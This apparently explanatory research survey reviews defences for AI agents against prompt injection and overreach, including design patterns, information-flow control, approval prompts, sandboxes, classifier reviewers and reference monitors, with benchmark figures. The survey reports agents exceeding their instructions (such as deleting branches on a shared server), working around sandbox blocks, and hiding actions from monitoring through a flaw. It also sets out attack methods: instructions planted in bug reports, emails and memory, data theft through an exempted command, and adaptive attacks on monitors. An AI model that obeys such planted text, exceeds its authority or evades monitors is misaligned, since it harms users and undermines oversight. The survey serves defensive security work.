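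### Designing agents for narrower jobs

Developers can avoid some of these losses by giving an agent a narrower job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current language models. They propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

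The strictest design is the action selector. The model picks an action from a fixed list to match the user's request and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot could link to a customer's last order or open the password settings. Outside text can't influence this agent, but the agent can't answer questions that require reading such text.

In the plan-then-execute design, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send the email. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but not add another action. The plan still has to be narrow, because if a file assistant commits only to finding and moving files, a planted instruction could make it move confidential files to a public drive. In the code-then-execute design, which CaMeL uses, the plan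 is a program that can also pass data to isolated models.

The map-reduce design uses a separate isolated model for each document. When an agent collects this month's invoices, for example, each model reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files. FIDES builds on the dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023.

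The last design, context minimisation, protects against text the user enters. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The agent turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the customer's words before the agent writes its answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness from planning ahead or using two models, because what a stranger wrote should rarely determine which actions it takes. Microsoft supports this with its finding that only 5 percent of the office tasks it counted were data-dependent. Programming is harder, because a coding agent often has to learn from documentation and code that strangers wrote. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered, an isolated model reduces this material to a formal description, for example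 by limiting function names to 30 characters. The coding agent then loses all explanations and examples in ordinary language.

Even 30 characters might be enough for an attack. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about the paper with the same title, suggested that an attacker might name a function "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which is 29 characters long and refers to a command that deletes files.

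### Short hints instead of guarantees

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) deliberately lets short messages pass between two agents. An exploring agent reads untrusted text but can't take privileged actions, while a safe agent can take those actions but never sees the text. Before each step, the exploring agent reviews the safe agent's actions so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Hints were limited to 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 on programming tasks. A second model checks each hint for signs of an attack.

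On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9 percent of tasks, one point more than the unprotected agent and about twice as many as CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Twin Agent, 41.5 percent of the time against the unprotected agent, and never against CaMeL. Twin Agent completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent in the Slack environment (66.7 percent, down from 90.5), but more in each of the other three.

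The programming test shows more clearly why hints are useful. The agents had to fix bugs described in reports from strangers, and some reports contained planted instructions to delete a file or write a secret code to a new file. With GPT-5.2, an unprotected agent fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs but obeyed 97 percent of the attacks. With no communication between the two halves of the agent, it obeyed no attacks but also fixed no bugs, because the half that could edit code received no information about them. Twin Agent fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs and obeyed none of the attacks.

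Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that a short message is unlikely to both get past the detector and persuade the safe agent to do harm. Ordinary software enforces the length limit, so the limit is a non-AI mitigation. But a harmful instruction can be short, and then only the detector and the safe agent can stop it. Both are models, so most of the protection still depends on AI.

To test this assumption, the researchers wrote attacks specifically for Twin Agent. They used a program to develop harmful hints, then planted instructions telling the exploring agent to copy them word for word, which it always did. At least one harmful hint passed the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and in 11 tasks, or 4.7 percent of the total, the safe agent followed such a hint. None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each. That suggests chance played a large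 part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying.

Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed, so developers can adjust the balance by changing the limit on hint length. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, each programming task cost about twice as much as with an ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. The design may suit a coding agent if a programmer reviews every change before using it, but not an agent that can make large payments unattended.

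### When everything becomes untrusted

Information-flow control tends to become stricter the longer an agent works, because each new piece of data can tighten the context's label and the rule for combining labels never loosens it. After reading one outside email and one salary file, an agent treats everything it writes as untrusted and secret, even a note about lunch. This over-labelling, also called label creep, blocks harmless actions.

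Starting a new session clears the labels but also loses the agent's progress. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to contain the labels instead. The main agent hands the untrusted data to a sub-agent and receives a sealed result, which affects the main agent's label only if it opens the result. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES, the sub-agent can do part of the work itself because it can use tools, though policies restrict which ones after it has read untrusted data. But if the main agent needs the result to choose its next action, it has to open the result and accept the stricter label.

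In Prudentia, the agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which removes its untrusted label. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks that each require a consequential action. Endorsing the email replaces ten approvals with one. But any instruction planted in the email becomes trusted too, so the user has to read it carefully before endorsing it. Prudentia doesn't offer a similar blanket approval for sharing secret data, because whether to share a secret usually depends on the recipient and the occasion.

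*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check for protecting secret data. After an agent has read a protected record, such as a medical diagnosis, ordinary software intercepts every message to a recipient whom the record's owner hasn't approved. A separate model compares the message with the protected records and answers only "safe" or "blocked", so the agent can still send unrelated messages, such as one about lunch. In tests, the agent leaked at most 3.3 percent of the protected items and completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best alternative defence. The software always runs the check, but the verdict comes from a model and can be wrong. The system is meant to stop people from talking an agent into revealing secrets, and Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences.

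More accurate labelling would prevent some over-labelling. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs a model used by measuring its attention, the part of its calculation that carries information from one token to another. If the model did not use an email to produce an answer, the answer doesn't need the email's label. The measurement takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy that blocks consequential actions based on untrusted data.

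The possible gain is limited. In the programs that Xu and colleagues examined, only 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no effect on the model's answer, so even perfect measurement would leave most labels in place. Sightline also misses some inputs that did affect an answer, and untrusted text that it misses loses its warning label. Its developers can set the miss rate to about 1 percent, but that rate holds on average for calls similar to those used to adjust the system, and an attacker has every reason to write text that is unlike them.

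## How much human attention do sandboxes and approval prompts cost or save?

When a policy blocks an agent's action, the software can ask the user to approve it instead of letting the task fail. Popular coding agents have usually asked for approval of far more actions than those a policy blocks. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, which can look things up on its own but needs approval for other tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could read files freely at launch but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

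Approval prompts require no change to the model, and they can stop honest mistakes as well as attacks. But they take time, and they only protect users who read them.

### How long a careful decision takes

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

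| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

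The best prompts more than halved the share of unsafe requests that people approved, but doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each version.

At these speeds, someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them if they were all the short kind, or 55 minutes if they were all the most effective kind. The agent also sits idle whenever its user is away from the screen. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval requests, one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

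### How people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true figures are probably worse.

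Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Once per session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

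The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic was promoting a feature that replaces human approval. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45 percent of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompts. Their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Someone who is busy programming and rarely sees an unsafe request is likely to do worse.

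Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend over months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while they commented on the code 22 percent less often. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, though, and reviewing finished code is a different job from answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

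Many users avoid the prompts. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Other users had told the agent never to ask about any command beginning with "python", which lets it run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent could act without asking. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

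Having users write rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of supervising a simulated day of agent actions. Some participants reviewed every action, some reviewed only the actions a model passed on to them, and some wrote four standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the assigned task. The model passed all seven overreaching actions on to the participants in its group, but across the study people explicitly approved most of the overreach.

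### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox reduces the need for approval prompts by limiting the damage an agent can do without asking. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, recommends that the operating system enforce these limits. If the agent's own software checks each command, it may allow a harmless-looking script and then have no control over the programs that the script starts. Limits set by the operating system cover those programs too.

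NVIDIA considers the first three restrictions in the table mandatory and recommends the other two. The last column gives typical examples of what the agent can no longer do.

| Restriction | Attacks it hinders | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Network access only to approved addresses | Sending out stolen data; taking remote control of the computer | Downloading software or data from unlisted sites |
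| No changes to files outside the project folder | Planting code that runs when the user opens a terminal | Installing tools for the whole computer; changing system settings |
| No changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the project | Adding commands that run automatically outside the sandbox; loosening the agent's permissions | Setting up its own extensions; updating its standing instructions |
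| No reading of files outside the project folder | Searching the computer for keys and private documents | Using code or notes from another project |
| No direct access to passwords and keys | Stealing them | Logging in to services, unless other software supplies the key |

NVIDIA allows no exceptions for configuration files, so users must edit these themselves even if they would have approved the agent's change. For other blocked actions, such as connecting to an unlisted site, it calls for a new approval every time. This is safer than a permanent exception, but it brings back some of the prompts that the sandbox removed.

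Developers can sometimes preserve a feature by moving the sensitive part outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code uploads its work to a code-hosting service. The real login details stay outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds them after checking that the agent is uploading to the permitted branch of the project. But someone has to build such a program for each service. The code editor Zed instead forbids its agent by default to write to the folder that holds a project's version history, so the agent can't record its own changes.

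### What the restrictions do to an agent's work

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how sandbox restrictions affected 12 current coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The strictest setting limited the network to 205 approved domains plus the agent maker's own servers, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, the drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Although Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop, it had the largest increase in average cost per task, at 167 percent. The smallest increase was 16 percent, for GPT-5.6 Luna.

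Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest setting. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5 percent without restrictions, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent with all the restrictions. Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights, which many agents would not have on a company computer anyway. The network and file limits had more effect on cost. On the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, the average cost was 1.75 times normal without administrator rights and 2.59 times normal with all the restrictions.

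Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. They looked for a way around it, such as building a tool from source code instead of downloading it, and often ran out of time. In runs where the network limit blocked an agent at all, it did so more than ten times on average. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of each one only from an error. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that agents in the code editor Cursor also kept repeating blocked commands. After Cursor changed the error messages to explain which restriction had caused the failure, the agents' test results improved significantly. Some of the loss that Davidovich and colleagues measured is therefore probably avoidable.

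Sandboxes also take work to build and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. Virtual machines, which simulate a separate computer, provide stronger isolation, but Cursor rejected them for its Mac version because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it didn't expect office workers to judge technical commands. At first, the product became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, and companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

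### How many prompts remain

Anthropic says sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies started from different rules and may have counted different things, so the figures don't show whose sandbox is better.

If an 84 percent reduction took someone from 100 prompts a day to 16, they could spend 33 seconds on each and finish in nine minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 quick decisions. They might not use the time that way, though. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

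Figures from OpenAI suggest that most of the approval prompts that remain after sandboxing do not matter much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox, and a model acting as reviewer approved 713. If the model was right, a person answering those 720 requests would have found only about one in 100 worth refusing, too few to keep them alert.

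### When a model approves the actions

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a model answer most of these requests. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer refused seven of the 10,000 actions. Codex found a safer alternative to four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Anthropic's version is called auto mode, and *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in this mode than under the previous default.

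Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscriptions to Claude Code in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is now the starting mode on every plan. Auto mode always allows certain read-only tools and changes to files within the project. A classifier judges most other actions, based only on the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. The classifier doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an instruction planted in them can't reach it directly.

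Both reviewers are learned filters and therefore AI mitigations, even though they replace a human control. The sandbox around Codex is a non-AI mitigation, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer only handles requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. If an attacker fools the reviewer, the sandbox still confines every action that Codex did not request to run outside it. Anthropic intends auto mode partly for situations where no sandbox is available, so protection there depends more on the classifier.

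| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | – |
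| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

The 17 percent miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate is plausibly between 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands and allowed only six that a tester had refused. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17 percent, largely because auto mode does not check some file edits.

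A wrongly blocked action takes less human attention than it would under a strict policy, because the agent can usually try something else. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed the injections in 19.03 percent of attempts with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Three Claude models obeyed none in auto mode, but recent Claude models had obeyed only 0.09 percent on average without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier added. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

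Neither company claims that its reviewer is always right. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review risky changes to live systems.

### Counting the approvals that policies save

Information-flow control can also reduce approval prompts. It labels data and blocks actions that break rules about those labels. If the software can show that an action follows the rules, nobody has to approve it as a precaution against prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests missed this benefit, and they propose two measures of it.

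Let *v*ᵢ be the number of actions in task *i* that need a person's approval, and let *n* be the number of tasks. Then

approval load = the sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks

completion with at most *k* approvals = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes six with no approvals, two with one approval each and one with three, and it fails the last. Its approval load is 5. It completes 60 percent of the tasks with no approvals, 80 percent with at most one and 90 percent with at most three.

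In this notation, the earlier comparisons that Kolluri and colleagues consider unfair set *k* to zero for protected agents and left it unlimited for unprotected ones. The reported loss of usefulness therefore comes partly from the difference in human help.

To compare the agents fairly, Kolluri and colleagues made the basic agent ask for approval before every consequential action, as many real products did. The agents with information-flow control asked only when an action failed a policy check. The table shows average results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

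| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with information-flow checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals, the first three agents completed similar shares of the tasks. The checks alone cut approvals by a third, and FIDES cut them by about 60 percent. Without any human help, FIDES completed twice as many tasks as the basic agent, although protected agents are usually less useful than unprotected ones.

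### How Prudentia avoids asking

FIDES doesn't show its planner which policies apply, so the planner may open an untrusted email unnecessarily and then need approval for everything that follows. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planner a description of the policies and labels. Before opening hidden text, the planner is supposed to state a reason for opening it and list the actions planned afterwards.

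If the planner has to read the text, it can either accept the untrusted label or ask the user to endorse the text. For the emailed list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If the agent only needs to read the list and report back, Prudentia can open it without interrupting the user for an endorsement.

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depended on the model. With o3-mini, it needed only slightly fewer approvals. With o4-mini, its load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2 percent, compared with 75.7 percent).

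Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a set of tests in which an agent operates a web browser on imitations of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on or upvote a post, but text on the page contains other instructions. Across four OpenAI models, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia.

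The basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals per task on average, because almost every click counted as consequential. Prudentia needed none and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. On Reddit with o3-mini, it completed 58.3 percent of tasks, compared with 25.0 percent for the basic agent, probably because hidden instructions could no longer distract it. But these tasks suit Prudentia unusually well, because an agent can do things like upvote a post without knowing what it says. An agent that had to answer the post would need to read it.

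### What simulated approvals leave out

No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval in successful AgentDojo runs without attacks, and assumed a user would approve them all. They also assumed a user would stop any harmful action caused by an attack. The experiment with paid testers makes this second assumption hard to believe.

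A careless click could let an attack through in any of these agents, because the user can approve an action that fails a policy check. The basic agent is the most exposed, since it asks for approval most often and its planner reads every planted instruction. Prudentia asks less often, but a careless endorsement can do more damage than a careless approval because the endorsement covers everything the agent later does with the text. Nobody has measured how carefully people read a document before endorsing it.

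The models are also old. A newer model might plan better and need fewer approvals, or take on longer tasks and need more.

Information-flow checks can replace only the approvals that guard against attacks. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent deleted branches from the shared server. If the agent had read nothing untrusted, an information-flow check would have allowed the deletion, because the decision came from the user's request.

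## Why do controls outside the model fail, and what does failure cost?

An agent that deletes the wrong branches does the same damage whether an attacker tricked it or it misread its user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, therefore proposes that developers treat the model as untrusted, however well trained, and have a separate, trusted part of the system check each action, whatever its cause, before it takes effect.

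### The model as an untrusted component

Operating systems already work this way. A program can open a file only through the operating system, which applies its own rules and doesn't rely on the program's good behaviour. In an agent, the model would likewise only propose actions, and a component called the reference monitor would check each one against a written policy and allow or reject it. The user, an administrator or the application's developer would set the policy, and no email or web page that the agent reads could extend it.

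The reference monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The researchers want this base to be small, because every added program could introduce a mistake. It also has to withstand any request the model might send. If the monitor stops a model from sending out a password, the attempt doesn't count as a breach.

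The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security and applies them to eleven attacks on AI products and tools. The last column follows the paper's summary, but the case studies mention a few more violations.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the permissions its task requires | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
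| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way around it | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Secret data does not reach unauthorised places, even indirectly | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread a prompt, write a bad policy or leave a bug in the monitor | 2 |

In one attack, an attacker used a document or website to plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The memory was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, so outside text should never have been able to change it. The app could also contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it.

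In another case, a hidden instruction in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with a common network command. Claude Code needed approval to run many of the commands that could send data to strangers, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted this one.

The researchers argue that the principles could have prevented these attacks. They made this judgement knowing how each attack worked, and did not test it by building the defences and repeating the attacks. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog Embrace the Red, which is one of the paper's listed affiliations. Most of the attacks steal data, which helps explain why all eleven broke the principle on information flow.

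### Actions that the monitor never sees

A monitor can only stop actions that pass through it. Agents work through command lines, programming languages, web services and graphical interfaces, so they often have several ways to do the same thing. Blocking an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent can write a program that sends email.

A control can also fail because of software that handles the agent's output. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, describes seven cases that his researchers presented in 2026. In each, a coding tool's sandbox failed because of how the agent interacted with trusted software outside it. Karliner concludes that the boundary has to include every system that trusts or acts on what the agent produces.

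The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a gap of this kind at OpenAI during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

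A monitor that checks only an agent's actions can't block harm done through the agent's writing, such as a misleading summary caused by a planted instruction. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

### Rules that allow too much

The approval check in the Claude Code attack worked as written, but its list of exempt commands was too broad. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described the same problem at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output had changed the limits of its own sandbox. Fogel also warned that some attacks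 succeed against agents with only two of the three powers in Willison's lethal trifecta, so Meta's Rule of Two is not a complete defence.

Tightening a rule can be hard even when the danger is obvious. One of the eleven attacks made Microsoft 365 Copilot hide a user's private data in a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. A monitor could reject links to unsafe addresses, but nobody can list every safe address on the web. A company could permit links only to its own sites, but then Copilot couldn't give its staff links to any other site.

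### Rules that miss what the user meant

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new job with each request, and the job may change as the agent works. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, it's unclear whether that includes the ones on a shared server. If the policy is wrong about which branches the agent may delete, the monitor will still reliably enforce it.

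An instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" is even harder to enforce. A salary may be sensitive when a colleague asks for it but not when the payroll office does, and formal policy languages cannot express that kind of judgement. Software that controls files and network connections also doesn't interpret the contents of the files.

A developer could have a model translate the user's words into a policy, but the translation may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an ideal test, in which the words and the policy must give the same answer for every action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can run it directly, because the words are often ambiguous. The paper suggests making the problem smaller by defining terms such as "trusted site" in advance and restricting how people may phrase requests and policies. It also calls for a limit on how far a policy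 can depart from the request, and describes all of this as open research.

### People who approve the wrong thing

Controls can fail because users stop reading approval prompts, administrators write policies that are too broad, or programmers leave bugs in the monitor. They can also fail when a user pastes a stranger's text into a request. Narisetty and colleagues point out that information-flow systems generally treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so they mislabel the pasted text from the start.

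In another of the eleven attacks, a web page led an agent through several ordinary-looking steps that ended with the agent running the attacker's code. The proposed defence requires the user's consent before the agent copies text from a browser into a command line, so it relies on the user to recognise a trick that fooled the agent.

Such decisions are unavoidable when an agent has to act on what strangers write. If the system asks the user to confirm each meeting request in an inbox, an attacker can try to fool the user with a convincing invitation.

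### Opposite results for the same control

Two studies from 2026 tested Progent, software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a least-privilege policy. One found almost no benefit, and the other found a large one.

The disappointing result comes from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 40 computing tasks and 56 planted attacks. *INFUSE* tests its own adaptation of Progent and a control based on CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that plans before reading outside text. Each percentage is based on about 200 combinations of task and attack, and the task figures come from runs under attack.

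| Model | Successful attacks: no control | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no control | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
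| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

None of the reductions was large enough to distinguish from chance. The only change that was large enough was the increase for Claude with Progent, and even that is doubtful because a spending cap cut Claude's runs short in the main benchmark, making Claude look safer than it was. Progent also reduced the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the team recorded it.

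Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations. Progent is designed for agents with separate tools, which let it distinguish a payment from a file search. The agent in INFUSE does everything by typing commands, so the team broke each command into parts and compared them with a list of what the task needed. The team's CaMeL-style control kept a policy based only on the user's request but left out CaMeL's isolated model and program interpreter.

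The scoring may also understate the control's benefit. A model judged each run and was instructed to count an agent as compromised if it followed a planted instruction even partially. A run could therefore count as a successful attack if the agent tried to obey, even though the control blocked it and prevented the harm. AgentDojo's scoring had a similar flaw in the FORGE tests.

Narisetty and colleagues got the better result when they tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. They then wrote an adaptive attack, one designed to beat Progent specifically. Because a model can draft and update Progent's policy, the attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. It succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

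The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tested only one handwritten template, and they did not test attacks that reach their goal using only permitted actions. Attacks on the office tasks failed even without Progent, so all of the improvement comes from the banking and Slack tasks. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this type.

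In this study too, Progent greatly reduced task completion. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2 percent to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. If completion fell by the same amount on harmless tasks, and 100 of every 10,000 tasks contained an attack, Progent would stop about 22 attacks and cause about 1,800 more tasks to fail. It would then be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than about 80 times as much harm as a failed task. The extra model calls would raise that threshold.

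The studies' results may differ largely because their agents use different tools. AgentDojo gives the agent separate tools for jobs such as sending money, which makes a forbidden action easy to recognise. A shell command can do almost anything, so an allowlist loose enough to permit the task may also permit the attack.

INFUSE provides more evidence that the software around a model matters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same, and only 22.4 percent worked again. Some of that drop could be chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once.

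### Will better models make outside controls unnecessary?

Relying on better models is tempting when controls lose this many tasks. The most effective additional defence in INFUSE was Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore planted instructions. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 percent for a small model and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent for a large one. Recent Claude models did far better in the tests that Anthropic commissioned, following only 0.09 percent of injections without auto mode.

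But the INFUSE attacks did not adapt to the defence. In a study that Narisetty and colleagues cite, adaptive attackers beat Meta-SecAlign 96 percent of the time and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve model-level defences tested. A low success rate also gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after 100. Even at 0.09 percent per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

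Newer models are not always safer either. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4 percent against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often carried out a planted instruction as if it were part of its job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of runs under attack, so a user who checked only the result would usually have seen nothing wrong.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that requests are often ambiguous, so a model that never obeys attackers can still misjudge what its user has authorised. The researchers want better models, because a model that proposes fewer bad actions leaves less for the monitor to catch, but they object to relying on the model alone.

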